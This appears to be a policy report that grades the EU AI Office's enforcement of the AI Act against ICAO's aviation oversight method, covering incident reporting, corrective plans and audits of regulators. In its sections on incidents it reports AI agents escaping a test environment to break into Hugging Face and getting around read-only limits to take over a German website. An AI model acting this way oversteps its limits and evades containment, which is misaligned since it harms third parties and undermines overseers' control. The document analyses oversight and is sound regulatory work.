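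Suppose inspectors find that an airline's mechanics have signed for checks they never did. ICAO's manual would have the authority proceed roughly like this:

1. It promptly tells the airline what the inspectors found.
2. It sets a deadline for a corrective action plan.
3. It judges whether the proposed actions and dates are appropriate, and only then accepts the plan.
4. It checks that the airline has carried out the plan.
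5. If the airline misses the deadline, the authority takes progressively stronger measures, such as fines, limits on operations, and suspension or revocation of the certificate.

If the mechanics signed because the airline gave them too little time, a plan to remind them of the rules should fail at step 3. If the problem keeps coming back, the authority can inspect more often. Before suspending or revoking a certificate, it has to give the airline its reasons in writing. ICAO also expects the authority to give its staff a detailed written enforcement policy, partly so that two airlines with the same problem get the same treatment.

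Recommendations from accident investigators need their own process. The state has to decide how the authority and the investigators work together, notify the companies concerned, set deadlines, and track each recommendation until it is fully implemented.

### From an incident report to a fine

The sequence starts with the serious-incident reports that Article 55 requires from providers of models with systemic risk. These are the deadlines in the Code of Practice:

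| Serious incident | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including cyberattacks and the theft of model weights | 5 days |
| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights | 15 days |

A cyberattack is treated as more urgent than a death because an attack can spread while people are still working out what happened. Signatories must then send an update at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it. The Commission has provided a standard reporting form since November 2025, according to Benin Web TV's *OpenAI : l’UE reçoit un rapport sur un site allemand détourné*.

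The reporting deadline runs from when the provider learns that its model was involved, so a company that monitors its agents badly gets more time. EU aviation law has the same weakness, although its deadline is shorter, at 72 hours after the airline becomes aware of the event.

In an FAQ cited by the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026), the AI Office describes technical compliance dialogues as its preferred first tool. The dialogues will continue, and may intensify, now that the Office has enforcement powers. It can use those powers if the dialogues don't settle its concerns.

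The structured dialogue under Article 93 is a formal version of the same conversation. If the provider offers commitments during the dialogue, such as better isolation of its tests, the Commission can make them binding and close the matter.

This is the AI Act's nearest equivalent to a corrective action plan, but the case can end too early. In ICAO's sequence, the regulator accepts the plan in step 3 and checks it in step 4. Article 93 allows the Commission to close the case at step 3 and doesn't mention a later check. EU competition law has a similar procedure, but it explicitly allows the Commission to reopen a case if the company breaks its commitments.

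If there is no agreement, the Commission can request measures, up to withdrawing the model from the market. As adopted in 2024, Article 93 lets it request compliance with Articles 53 and 54, which cover documentation, copyright and the appointment of an EU representative. Article 93 doesn't mention Article 55, which contains the duties to report incidents and reduce risks. To request that a provider reduce a systemic risk, the Commission first needs an evaluation that raises a serious concern. A provider that reported its incidents late might therefore be fined without first receiving a formal request to improve.

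The last step is a fine under Article 101, which covers intentional or negligent infringements. The Commission must consider how serious the infringement was and how long it lasted. Christoph notes that the maximum fine, 3% of turnover, is lower than under the Digital Services Act (6%) or the GDPR (4%).

Most of these steps were still unused on 4 December 2026, as far as the public record shows:

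| Step | Used? |
|---|---|
| Serious-incident report | Yes, by OpenAI and Anthropic |
| Technical compliance dialogue | Yes |
| Request for information | Yes, in August and November |
| Evaluation by the AI Office | No public record |
| Structured dialogue and binding commitments | No public record |
| Requested measures, including withdrawal | No public record |
| Fine | No |

The Commission had probably not formally opened an investigation by 9 November, although The Brussels Times' *EU launches investigation into new incident of OpenAI's takeover* and Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* both describe investigations. That day, Virkkunen told ECO and other Portuguese media that the first actions are always requests for information and that it was "also possible" to open investigations. She is unlikely to have said this if the Commission had already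 formally opened one.

### Is there a policy, a database or a closed case?

The AI Office doesn't seem to have published an enforcement policy. Its FAQ gives the order in which it prefers to use its tools, and a Commission official told Soares that it intends to maintain a "constructive dialogue" with providers. Neither explains how long a dialogue may last before the Office moves on, or which problems are serious enough for the Office to skip it. The Office may have internal rules, since the 2026 recruitment call mentioned enforcement manuals.

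Written criteria would be especially useful under political pressure. Soares reports that when the Commission announced an €890 million fine for Google under another EU law, Donald Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and threatened that it would pay "a very big price". Boursorama's *L'Europe peut-elle vraiment protéger ses citoyens des dérives de l'IA?* (2026) reports that an EU official acknowledged to the news agency AFP that Europe's dependence on American technology makes it harder to act against American companies. With a policy written in advance, the Commission could show that it had treated an American provider like any other.

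It is also unclear whether the incident reports go into a database with common categories. The standard form would make this easy, because every provider answers the same questions. But Virkkunen said in November that the Commission had received reports and still lacked an overall picture. With a database, she could have counted the incidents that companies had reported, though not those they had missed.

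The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs a public monitor of AI incidents that draws on news stories. It distinguishes incidents, where AI has caused harm, from hazards, where it plausibly could. The OECD's *EU Warns of Security Risks as AI Systems Escape Test Environments* (2026) classes a story about EU officials' warnings as a hazard because the story mentioned no actual harm. The label fits the story, but agents had already broken into Hugging Face by then, so counting incidents from such labels would give the wrong number. The AI Office could do better because it gets its reports from the companies and can ask them questions.

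The AI Office is not known to have closed any case with a public decision. Companies may well have fixed problems after informal dialogues with the Office, which has good reasons to keep the details confidential. It could still publish the number of problems it has found and closed, as ICAO does with its own findings.

The Commission already announces when it closes cases under other EU laws. In April 2024, it opened a case under the Digital Services Act about TikTok Lite, an app that paid users to watch videos. TikTok promised to withdraw the rewards programme from the EU, and in August 2024 the Commission made the promise binding, closed the case and announced the result.

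Fines take much longer. Christoph points out that the Commission opened proceedings against X (formerly Twitter) within months of the Digital Services Act's rules taking effect for the largest platforms, but issued no fines in the first year. It fined X €120 million in December 2025, two years after opening the case. If AI cases take as long, a provider investigated now would be fined around the end of 2028, so the lack of fines after four months is weak evidence of how strict the AI Office will be.

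### What happened after the Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well two of its models could carry out cyberattacks. According to Swissinfo's *Bruselas dice que tiene «buena colaboración» con OpenAI tras su incidente cibernético*, OpenAI had removed the mechanisms that normally stop such behaviour to measure the models' full abilities. It had meant to isolate the test from the internet, but the agents got out and broke into Hugging Face's systems.

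Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack* dates the start of the attack to 9 July. OpenAI's technical report, published in August, says the company discovered on 20 July that its agents were probably responsible. Under the Code, which OpenAI has signed, the five-day deadline for a cyberattack would then have been 25 July.

On 23 July the Commission's digital spokesman, Thomas Regnier, confirmed that OpenAI had notified the Commission of the incident and that the two had been in contact about it. He called this "good collaboration" and gave no details. The Commission hasn't published the date of the notification, but if the notification was the formal incident report, OpenAI met the deadline.

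Brando Benifei, the member of the European Parliament who complained that the EU had learned of the incident from a company blog post, also urged the AI Office to use its powers more actively, according to 高. The Commission replied that OpenAI had told it before the news became public. Benifei may not have known this, though his complaint fits what Virkkunen later admitted about other incidents.

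The AI Office could not order anything until 2 August. On 24 August, it sent developers general safety questions. Virkkunen said the topics included whether models run in environments they cannot break out of (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). The Office sent detailed questions about the incidents only on 6 November, 15 weeks after Regnier's confirmation.

Measured against ICAO's sequence, the response looks like this:

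| ICAO's step | Public record by 4 December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Tell the company about the deficiency | OpenAI reported the incident itself; the Office later judged its voluntary documents insufficient |
| Set a deadline for a plan | None known |
| Judge and accept the plan | None known; the Office asked on 6 November what had changed |
| Verify the repair | None known |
| Escalate if the repair fails | Not reached |

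It's strange that the Office had to ask what had changed. Under the Code, OpenAI should have sent updates around 20 August, 17 September and 15 October if the incident was unresolved, or a final report analysing the causes if it was resolved. Regnier said in September that an incident report couldn't be a mere formality and had to describe the planned measures precisely. Either OpenAI's reports lacked detail, or the Office wanted to see whether OpenAI had carried out the measures in them. The second would be a good sign, because such a check is close to ICAO's step 4.

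An aviation authority would probably have moved faster, at least in principle. It could have written to OpenAI in July, asked for a plan within two weeks, and limited similar tests until it had accepted one. But the attack began about three weeks before the AI Office had the power to do this, and OpenAI had no certificate that the Office could restrict.

The AI Act's strongest measures also fit the problem badly. Withdrawing a model from the market stops customers from using it, but the agents escaped from OpenAI's own test. The Office would need OpenAI to change how it runs tests, and could pursue this through binding commitments or, after an evaluation, by requesting that OpenAI reduce the risk.

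### Does the Act cover a test that goes wrong?

Any such request would face a legal dispute. The Act excludes research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, except for tests in real-world conditions. In September, Benifei and three other members of the European Parliament said this left people and companies in Europe "at the mercy" of dangerous experiments. They also regretted that the EU had dropped its planned rules on who pays for damage caused by AI.

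Regnier disagreed, telling AFP that the Act can apply to any provider from the testing phase if a loss of control has consequences for the EU's market, such as cyberattacks. A Commission official quoted by Punto Informatico took a narrower position, saying that the Commission won't apply the rules during testing, but that they become applicable if the model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market, "as happened in the case of Hugging Face". Hardwareluxx reports that specialists think the Act doesn't apply to these incidents.

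The Commission's case is probably stronger for GPT-5.6 Sol than for the other model. Swissinfo describes the other model as still in pre-release, which suggests that GPT-5.6 Sol was already on sale, and a test of a released model is hard to call a test "before" release. OpenAI could reply that the tested version had its safeguards removed and was not the one it sells.

Even if the Commission's interpretation prevails, it only helps after an escape. The Office could demand that OpenAI repair a test environment that had already failed, but perhaps not one that was about to fail. In aviation, an inspector who finds a cracked part can order a repair before it fails.

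### A second case: the German website

A less famous incident raises more doubts about the reporting. In May 2026, OpenAI's agents took over a website where German-speaking programmers share information. The agents were only permitted to read the site, but they got around the restriction and used the site as a message board, apparently to exchange tips on their tasks. Benin Web TV reports more than 15,000 edits, and The Brussels Times reports about 18,000 messages.

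Outside researchers documented the takeover, and Reuters reported it in early September. On 7 September, Regnier confirmed that the Commission had received an incident report from OpenAI, but he didn't say when it arrived. If it arrived only after the news broke, it came almost four months after the event. OpenAI may not have known earlier, or may not have considered the takeover a serious incident, since under the Act that term covers only events with grave consequences, such as serious harm to property. OpenAI disputes some of the researchers' interpretations and says it worked with outside experts in good faith.

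This would have been the more useful report for an authority looking for trends. Agents had already ignored limits on what they could do online two months before the attack on Hugging Face. A report in May or June might have led the Commission to ask about test environments before July, which it could have done without formal powers. By October, Virkkunen was listing losses of control at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and organisations that test models for others, according to Punto Informatico. The detailed questions in November went only to OpenAI and Anthropic.

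### The marks for CE-8

Both scores for CE-8 are 0%. The lenient score depends on two failed questions.

**Q29. Is there mandatory reporting into a common database? Without public evidence.** The reporting duty exists, companies use it, and there is a standard form, but it's unclear whether there is a common database. The Office could settle this by confirming that it has one and publishing the categories. A stricter marker could fail the question because the duty is much narrower than ICAO's. Only providers of the most capable models have to report, and only serious incidents, so a testing company wouldn't have to report a near miss. Virkkunen's lack of an overall picture also suggests that the system wasn't working well in November.

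**Q30. Are there deadlines, accepted corrective plans and verified closure? Failed.** The Hugging Face case is the best-documented test. DN reports that on 6 November, 15 weeks after the Commission confirmed the notification, the Office was still asking how the companies had corrected their practices. If it had accepted a corrective action plan, it would have known the answer, or at least what the companies had promised. The Office may have handled smaller problems properly in its confidential dialogues, and an ICAO auditor would look at those files too. But the Act doesn't require a plan with a deadline, and it lets the Commission close a case before checking that the problem has been fixed.

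The short time since August is a reasonable excuse for the lack of fines, but a weaker one for the lack of a deadline for a written plan, since setting one requires only a letter. This mark could change if the Office published even a short account of how it closed the Hugging Face case, with the dates and the check it made.

**Q31. Is there a written, graduated enforcement policy? Without public evidence.** Enforcement under the AI Act escalates from questions to fines, and the FAQ adds that dialogue comes first. ICAO asks for a more detailed policy, but it is meant for the authority's staff, so an internal manual would be enough. Outsiders would still benefit from a public version. The organisations that wrote to the Commission in July argued that the regime's credibility depends on using penalties "in appropriate circumstances", and providers can't know what those are.

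**Q32. Does anyone track recommendations from investigations? Failed.** The EU has no independent investigator for AI incidents, so there are no official recommendations to track. The question still applies because ICAO expects a state to have an investigator, and marking it not applicable would reward the EU for the same gap that made it fail Q4. In the German website case, researchers outside the Commission worked out what had happened, but nobody has the job of turning their findings into recommendations and checking a year later whether OpenAI and its competitors have followed them.

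## Whether the benchmark is a fair and useful test

The marks for the AI Office mean little unless ICAO's method is a sensible way to judge it. The case for using the method rests on three premises:

1. Effective implementation (EI), the percentage that ICAO calculates, tracks safety, so states with higher scores tend to have fewer accidents.
2. The eight elements describe how to supervise dangerous activities in general and are not peculiar to aviation.
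3. The AI Office does a job comparable to that of a state's aviation authority.

Some evidence links ICAO's effective implementation (EI) scores to safety, but it is weaker than ICAO tends to suggest. The eight elements seem to work fairly well outside aviation. The AI Office's job is comparable to that of an aviation authority, although few aviation authorities work under the same conditions.

### Does a higher score mean safer flying?

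ICAO's *State of Global Aviation Safety* (2013) describes EI as a "leading safety indicator", meaning one that gives a warning before accidents happen. An earlier ICAO report, quoted in Flight Safety Foundation's *Partners and Programs*, claimed that EI "was shown to correlate with accident rates". *Effective implementation (EI)*, an entry in ICAO's catalogue of indicators, defines EI more modestly, as a measure of a state's capability for oversight and an indication of how far it complies with ICAO's provisions. A state could do well on both and still have a year with many accidents.

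ICAO has tried to show the effect of its audits by comparing the actual number of fatal accidents from 1975 to 2024 with a projection. The projection applies the lowest annual accident rate from 1975 to 1999 to the air traffic of the whole period. The actual number of accidents fell over the period, which ICAO credits to its audits "together with other contributing factors", including better technology, other oversight measures and growing concern about safety.

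Using the lowest rate is cautious, because an average rate would have made the improvement look bigger. But the projection assumes that without the audits, flying would never have become safer than in its best year before 1999. This is hard to believe, since airlines were also installing better systems to warn pilots of mountains and other aircraft. ICAO can't easily separate the effect of the audits from the effect of these systems, because it has audited nearly every state and has no control group. It could have checked whether states whose scores rose had fewer accidents afterwards than states whose scores fell, but it didn't.

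Independent research supports ICAO to some extent. Spence, Fanjoy and colleagues (2015), in *International standardization compliance in aviation*, compared states' airline fatalities with their compliance with ICAO standards. They used negative binomial regression, a method for counts that vary a lot, such as deaths when most states have none and a few have hundreds. They found that fatalities were related to compliance, and that fatality rates were also associated with a state's GDP and population. Spence's master's thesis, *International Standardization Compliance in Aviation* (2013), had found that the fatality rate falls as compliance rises, and that this result was statistically significant regardless of a state's wealth or the size of its commercial aviation.

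These are the most direct tests, but a correlation across countries can have other causes. The peer-reviewed article *Governance and effectiveness in aviation safety oversight* (2026) compares EI with the Worldwide Governance Indicators, which rate how well countries are run. States with more effective governments tend to have higher EI. These states presumably also have better-equipped airports, more reliable weather services and richer airlines, which would prevent some accidents even if the inspectors did nothing.

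Fatal accidents are also too rare to be a good measure of a single state's safety oversight. In 2012, there were nine among about 31 million scheduled flights. At that rate, a country with 50,000 flights a year would have one about every 70 years, so most small countries have none in most decades, even if their inspectors are poor.

All accidents, including those without deaths, are more common, but the figures are still noisy. This table combines ICAO's accident data for 2012 with its audit results:

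| UN region | Average EI | Accidents | Accidents per million flights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Africa | Below world average | 5 | 5.3 |
| Oceania | Below world average | 0 | 0 |
| Asia | Above world average | 23 | 2.7 |
| Europe | Above world average | 30 | 4.3 |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | Above world average | 12 | 4.0 |
| Northern America | Above world average | 29 | 2.7 |
| World | 61% | 99 | 3.2 |

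Africa, Asia and Northern America fit the theory, but Europe had more accidents than its EI would suggest, and Oceania had none. These exceptions don't disprove the theory, since ICAO warns that regional accident rates are volatile where there is little traffic. Its regional EI averages also seem to count every state equally, while most of Oceania's flights are in Australia and New Zealand, which both scored above the world average. Still, this table alone is weak evidence that EI predicts accidents.

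A single year can also mislead in the other direction. According to Travel News' *ICAO report shows drop in aviation safety*, the world's accident rate rose from 1.87 per million flights in 2023 to 2.56 in 2024. Oversight is unlikely to have become more than a third worse in a year.

EI can also change a lot between audits. In ICAO's comparison of successive audits, scores rose by a net 4.94 points on average, which ICAO takes as a sign that its programme works. But 47 of the 89 scores moved by 15 points or more, and 21 of those fell. Some of this movement probably reflects real changes in oversight, which make old scores less reliable as a guide to the present. Some probably reflects the questions, the auditors or how well the state prepared.

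Even the world average is uncertain by about one percentage point. ICAO gave 67.71% for the end of 2024 in a paper for its 2025 Assembly and 68.67% in its report on the same period.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

A high score does not guarantee good oversight, as the United States shows. In 2013, ICAO listed it among the states above the world average. The two ICAO members in the Northern America region, the United States and Canada, seem to have scored between 91% and 95%. Yet in March 2017, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certified the Boeing 737 MAX with a design flaw that contributed to two crashes and 346 deaths.

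The flaw was in flight-control software called MCAS, which could push the aircraft's nose down without any action by the pilots. It relied on a single sensor at a time, so one faulty reading could trigger it repeatedly. US law lets the FAA delegate certification work to a manufacturer's own employees, and Boeing engineers did much of the work on the MAX. Boeing made MCAS more powerful during development, but the FAA didn't fully understand how the final version worked. An international panel of aviation authorities and a committee of the US House of Representatives later criticised how the FAA had supervised the certification.

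A Lion Air 737 MAX crashed in Indonesia in October 2018, and an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed in March 2019. After the first crash, the FAA issued an emergency airworthiness directive that reminded pilots how to respond, but it let the MAX keep flying. After the second, China, the EU and many other countries grounded the MAX before the FAA did.

ICAO's audits were unlikely to catch the FAA's problem with the MAX. When a state delegates functions, ICAO tells it to keep enough staff to deal with the other organisation and "process information provided by that entity". The FAA had the staff, rules and procedures, but important information didn't reach the right people in time. An auditor with a two-week visit and several hundred questions can hardly discover that about one aircraft. The American score was also old. It probably came from the 2005 to 2010 audit cycle, years before the FAA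 certified the MAX.

The accident statistics don't help either, because ICAO assigns accidents to the region where they happen. The two crashes therefore count against Asia and Africa and don't affect Northern America's record. Anyone comparing EI with accidents by location would blame the wrong regulators. The same could happen with AI if a model that one country supervises causes harm in another.

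So a high score is weak evidence of good oversight. A low score is more informative, because an authority that has no right to visit a company won't discover anything there, however good its staff are. Most of the AI Office's marks so far are either failures or gaps in the public record. The 737 MAX is therefore a better reason to distrust a supervisor that scores 95% than to stop criticising the AI Office.

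The Boeing case shows what could go wrong even if the AI Office later scored better. The EU relies on developers to evaluate their own models, which gives them more freedom than Boeing had, since the FAA still had to approve its aircraft. If a developer made a model much more capable shortly before release and updated only part of its safety report, the AI Office could have excellent checklists and still miss the change.

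### Are the elements peculiar to aviation?

ICAO already uses the elements for a second purpose, auditing aviation security, which is the protection of flights from hijackers and bombers. The eight security elements follow the same order, from legislation to "resolution of security concerns". Approval includes certifying the people who screen passengers and bags. Surveillance becomes "quality control", and ICAO explicitly adds tests to the list of methods. Resolving problems includes responding to "acts of unlawful interference", ICAO's term for crimes such as hijacking.

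Aviation security is in some ways closer to AI than aviation safety is, because it deals with opponents who look for weaknesses. An inspector who tries to get a fake weapon through a checkpoint does much the same as an evaluator who secretly tests a model's safeguards. But ICAO's security and safety lists apply to the same states under the same treaty, so the security list is weak evidence that the elements would suit a different industry.

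Banking is a better test of whether ICAO's elements apply outside aviation, because its supervisors wrote their own list. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, a group of central banks and supervisors, publishes Core Principles that cover legal powers, resources, licensing, continuing supervision and the power to make banks correct problems. The International Monetary Fund and the World Bank assess countries against them. The principles overlap heavily with ICAO's elements, which suggests that the elements describe supervision in general.

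Assessors of bank supervision use four grades, from compliant to non-compliant, so they can give partial credit for an unfinished system. The AI Office would probably score higher on this scale for Q5, which it failed because only some of its binding rules are detailed enough. But it could do worse on independence, because the Basel principles require supervisors to be operationally independent, while ICAO leaves this to each state. The AI Office is part of the Commission, whose leaders also make trade and industrial policy.

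The lack of agreed technical standards is a more serious objection. ICAO's texts on approval and surveillance refer to "the established requirements". An aviation inspector can look up how much rest a pilot needs or how often a mechanic has to check an engine. For the most capable AI models, the binding rules are general, and experts still disagree about which tests are useful. The AI Office could satisfy the questions on surveillance by checking every provider on schedule, even if nobody has shown that the requirements make models safer.

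This objection is strongest for CE-2, which covers the rules themselves, and for parts of CE-6 and CE-7. An authority doesn't need technical standards to have legal access, competent staff, a secure place to work, a way to warn developers or a record of whether a company fixed a known problem. It may need better staff without standards, because it has to judge each case on its merits. Aviation got many of its standards by investigating accidents and collecting reports, so the questions on incident records and independent investigation are about how a field acquires standards.

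AI models are also replaced faster than aircraft. Airlines have flown versions of the Boeing 737 since the 1960s, while a developer may replace its best AI model within months. If the AI Office planned to evaluate each provider's leading model once a year, it could easily finish its report on a model that few people still used.

Aviation authorities partly solve this problem by checking how an airline trains its pilots and maintains its aircraft instead of inspecting every flight. Those practices change more slowly than the flight schedule. The AI Office could similarly check how a developer tests its models, decides on releases and secures its test environments. It would still have to test some models, because even a good process can produce a dangerous model.

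If anything, ICAO's method is too lenient about speed. ICAO gave states more than eight months to get used to its latest set of questions, and a leading AI model may not stay in the lead that long. An authority that took that long to update its own tests would always be testing for outdated risks, but it might still get a satisfactory mark for having a procedure.

### Is the AI Office comparable to an aviation authority?

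The most common defence of the AI Office is that it is new. It has had enforcement powers for only four months, and hardly any authority could complete a full cycle of inspections in that time. ICAO's formula makes no allowance for new authorities, and a state that set up its civil aviation authority last year has to answer the same questions as France.

ICAO accepts that a late start can explain a low score. It suggests that accident investigation, air navigation services and aerodromes may score lower because they joined the audits only in 2005. These three areas averaged about 63% in 2024, compared with about 76% for the three that ICAO has audited since 1999. ICAO doesn't adjust the scores for the late start, and the gap remains after almost 20 years.

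There is a good reason for not making allowances. Passengers face the same risk whether their country's authority is one year old or fifty, and the people who use AI models can't wait for the AI Office to mature either. Youth also explains some of the marks much better than others:

- Four months is a good excuse for the lack of fines and completed evaluations.
- It is a weaker excuse for gaps in staffing plans, training and manuals. The Commission created the AI Office in January 2024 and had more than two years to prepare for enforcement.
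- It is no excuse for the missing right to inspect premises or the missing independent investigator, because those are gaps in the law.

The second difficulty is that most of the leading providers are based outside the EU. In aviation, each state supervises the airlines based there, and other states rely heavily on that supervision. The EU Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) checks foreign airlines before they may fly to the EU commercially, but those airlines already hold a certificate from their home authority. An American model provider has no such certificate, so the AI Office has to do a home authority's work from abroad.

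Surveillance is harder when the companies are abroad, but aviation authorities still do it. The FAA and EASA inspect foreign repair stations, whose owners let them in because they would lose their approval if they refused. The AI Office has no approval to withhold because EU lawmakers chose not to license models. It would be odd to excuse the Office from carrying out inspections because of that choice.

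The division of work with national authorities matters less for the scoring than it seems. ICAO judges a state as a whole, however many agencies share the work, while the AI Office's scorecard covers only general-purpose models and leaves out most of the supervision of finished AI systems. The scorecard is therefore more like one of ICAO's audit areas than a full audit. The closest area is probably airworthiness, which includes aircraft design and manufacture in states that have those industries. States score highest in that area, at 82.5%, so comparing the AI Office with the overall average of 68.67% may be rather generous to it.

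The EU can be tested against the benchmark even though it is not a state. According to ICAO's *Universal Safety Oversight Audit Programme Continuous Monitoring Approach Results* (2019), the programme has adapted to audit regional organisations that oversee safety on behalf of several states. The AI Office would presumably be an unusual case for ICAO, but it wouldn't require a new kind of audit.

It is fair to ask the AI Office the same kinds of questions as an aviation authority. But any comparison of its percentage with a national average should mention that the average state has overseen aviation safety for decades and mostly supervises domestic companies, or the comparison is less fair.

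### Who audits the auditor?

The biggest practical difference between a state's aviation authority and the AI Office is probably that the authority knows outsiders will eventually examine its work, while the AI Office doesn't have to expect this.

ICAO's audits put pressure on states even though ICAO can't fine anyone. At first, most of the results weren't public. AeroSafety World (2008), the magazine of the Flight Safety Foundation, found that the public could download results from the 2005 to 2010 audit cycle for only 28 of 190 states. Half of those 28 had published the full report, and the rest only a one-page chart. But officials from other states could read the confidential reports, so a government deciding whether to let in a foreign airline could see what ICAO had found. No foreign government has a similar right to read an assessment of the AI Office.

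Since 1992, the FAA has run its own programme to assess whether the authorities of countries whose airlines fly to the United States meet ICAO's standards, using the same eight elements. If an authority fails, its airlines can normally keep their existing American routes but can't add new ones. India lost its top rating in 2014, Thailand in 2015 and Mexico in 2021, and all three had been on ICAO's 2013 list of states with above-average EI. Either their oversight had got worse, or the FAA and ICAO differed on what was good enough.

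Indonesia shows how ICAO audits, FAA ratings and EU bans can reinforce one another. ICAO audited the country in February 2007, between fatal crashes on New Year's Day and in March. The results, reproduced in AeroSafety World, correspond to an EI of about 55%, against an average of about 60% for the 66 states audited by then. Indonesia published its 272-page report. In April, the FAA downgraded the country's safety rating, and in July the EU banned all Indonesian airlines from its airspace. The audit score alone might have embarrassed the government briefly, but losing access to two of the world's biggest markets was expensive. The FAA restored the rating in 2016, and the EU lifted its last restrictions in 2018.

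Within the EU, EASA inspects the national aviation authorities. It records deficiencies, expects corrective action and reports to the Commission, which can enforce the findings by taking a member state to court. So the EU already accepts that regulators themselves need to be inspected.

ICAO gets some scrutiny from its members. According to ICAO, experts nominated by states independently reviewed the audit programme's methods after the 2016 Assembly recommended a review. A later advisory group made 41 recommendations, of which ICAO had implemented 27 by the end of 2024. States can also publish comments on their audits and send ICAO safety recommendations. Greece did so after a fatal crash in 2005, asking ICAO to follow up its findings in more depth and to put pressure on states that were slow to act. ICAO replied that its new audit approach already dealt with this, AeroSafety World reports.

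The AI Office does have overseers, but none of them works like ICAO:

| Supervisor | Who examines it | What the examiner can do |
|---|---|---|
| State aviation authority | ICAO | Publish its score and raise a Significant Safety Concern |
| Foreign aviation authority | FAA | Stop its airlines from adding American routes |
| National aviation authority in the EU | EASA | Require corrective action and report to the Commission |
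| AI Office | European Parliament | Ask questions, influence the budget, dismiss the whole Commission |
| AI Office | European Court of Auditors | Publish findings and recommendations |
| AI Office | European Commission | Report on the Office by August 2028 |

Parliament has been the most active. Questions from its members produced the first official figure for the size of the safety unit, and members have publicly criticised the handling of the summer's incidents. But they learn mostly what the Commission decides to tell them. Their strongest power, a vote to dismiss all the commissioners, is out of proportion to a dispute about a missing inspection manual.

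The European Court of Auditors, which checks how the EU spends its money, could do something closer to an ICAO audit. It can demand documents, interview officials and assess whether a programme achieves its aims, and the Commission has to reply in public. Its critical May 2024 report on the EU's investment in AI covered money and coordination and came out before the AI Act entered into force, so it didn't assess the supervision of models. The Court chooses its own subjects, and there is no public sign that it has chosen this one.

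Article 112 of the AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires the Commission to evaluate by 2 August 2028 how the AI Office functions, whether it has enough powers, and whether it needs upgrading or more resources. These are good questions, and they overlap with CE-1 and CE-3. But the AI Office is part of the Commission, so the Commission will be evaluating itself. A state also assesses itself before an ICAO audit, but ICAO then sends auditors, and the AI Act provides for no equivalent visit.

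The Commission could partly fix this by asking outsiders to do the evaluation and giving them access to internal files. These evaluators could also settle many of the questions that the scorecard left open for lack of public evidence. Even then, no airline route or market access would depend on the result.

### Certifying countries instead of companies

Robert Trager, a political scientist at Oxford, and colleagues from universities, research institutes and AI companies proposed a system with such consequences in *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023). An International AI Organization would set minimum standards for overseeing civilian AI and check whether each jurisdiction's regulation meets them. It would certify countries and leave them to regulate their own companies, as ICAO does with airlines.

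The sanctions would be trade restrictions. Participating states would ban imports of goods whose supply chains contain AI from uncertified jurisdictions, and could also stop supplying those jurisdictions with things that AI developers need, such as specialised chips. A country that refused to regulate AI would lose customers and supplies. The proposal combines ICAO's audits with something like the FAA's restrictions on foreign airlines.

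The idea has two main attractions. Governments could keep foreign inspectors away from their companies' secrets, because the inspectors would examine the regulator. The organisation could also stay fairly small, since national authorities would do most of the work.

The trade sanctions are the weak point. An aircraft has to land at an airport, where officials can see which country registered it. AI can reach a customer over the internet or as a small part of another product. An importer may not know which models its suppliers used, so customs officers would need a reliable way to trace them. A ban could also lead to disputes under international trade law, and few governments would want to start by banning products from the United States or China, where most of the leading developers are.

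More than three years later, no such organisation exists, and no state makes imports depend on how another state oversees AI. The closest step is the international network's work on shared testing methods, which could one day give an auditor standards to use. The UN has set up a scientific panel on AI and a regular dialogue between governments, but neither inspects regulators.

The EU could still invite a review without waiting for a treaty. Britain, Japan or another member of the testing network could send a few experts to examine the AI Office's files, and the EU could do the same for them. The experts could not impose sanctions, but neither could ICAO's first auditors. Some of the experts would also know from experience how hard it is to evaluate a model.
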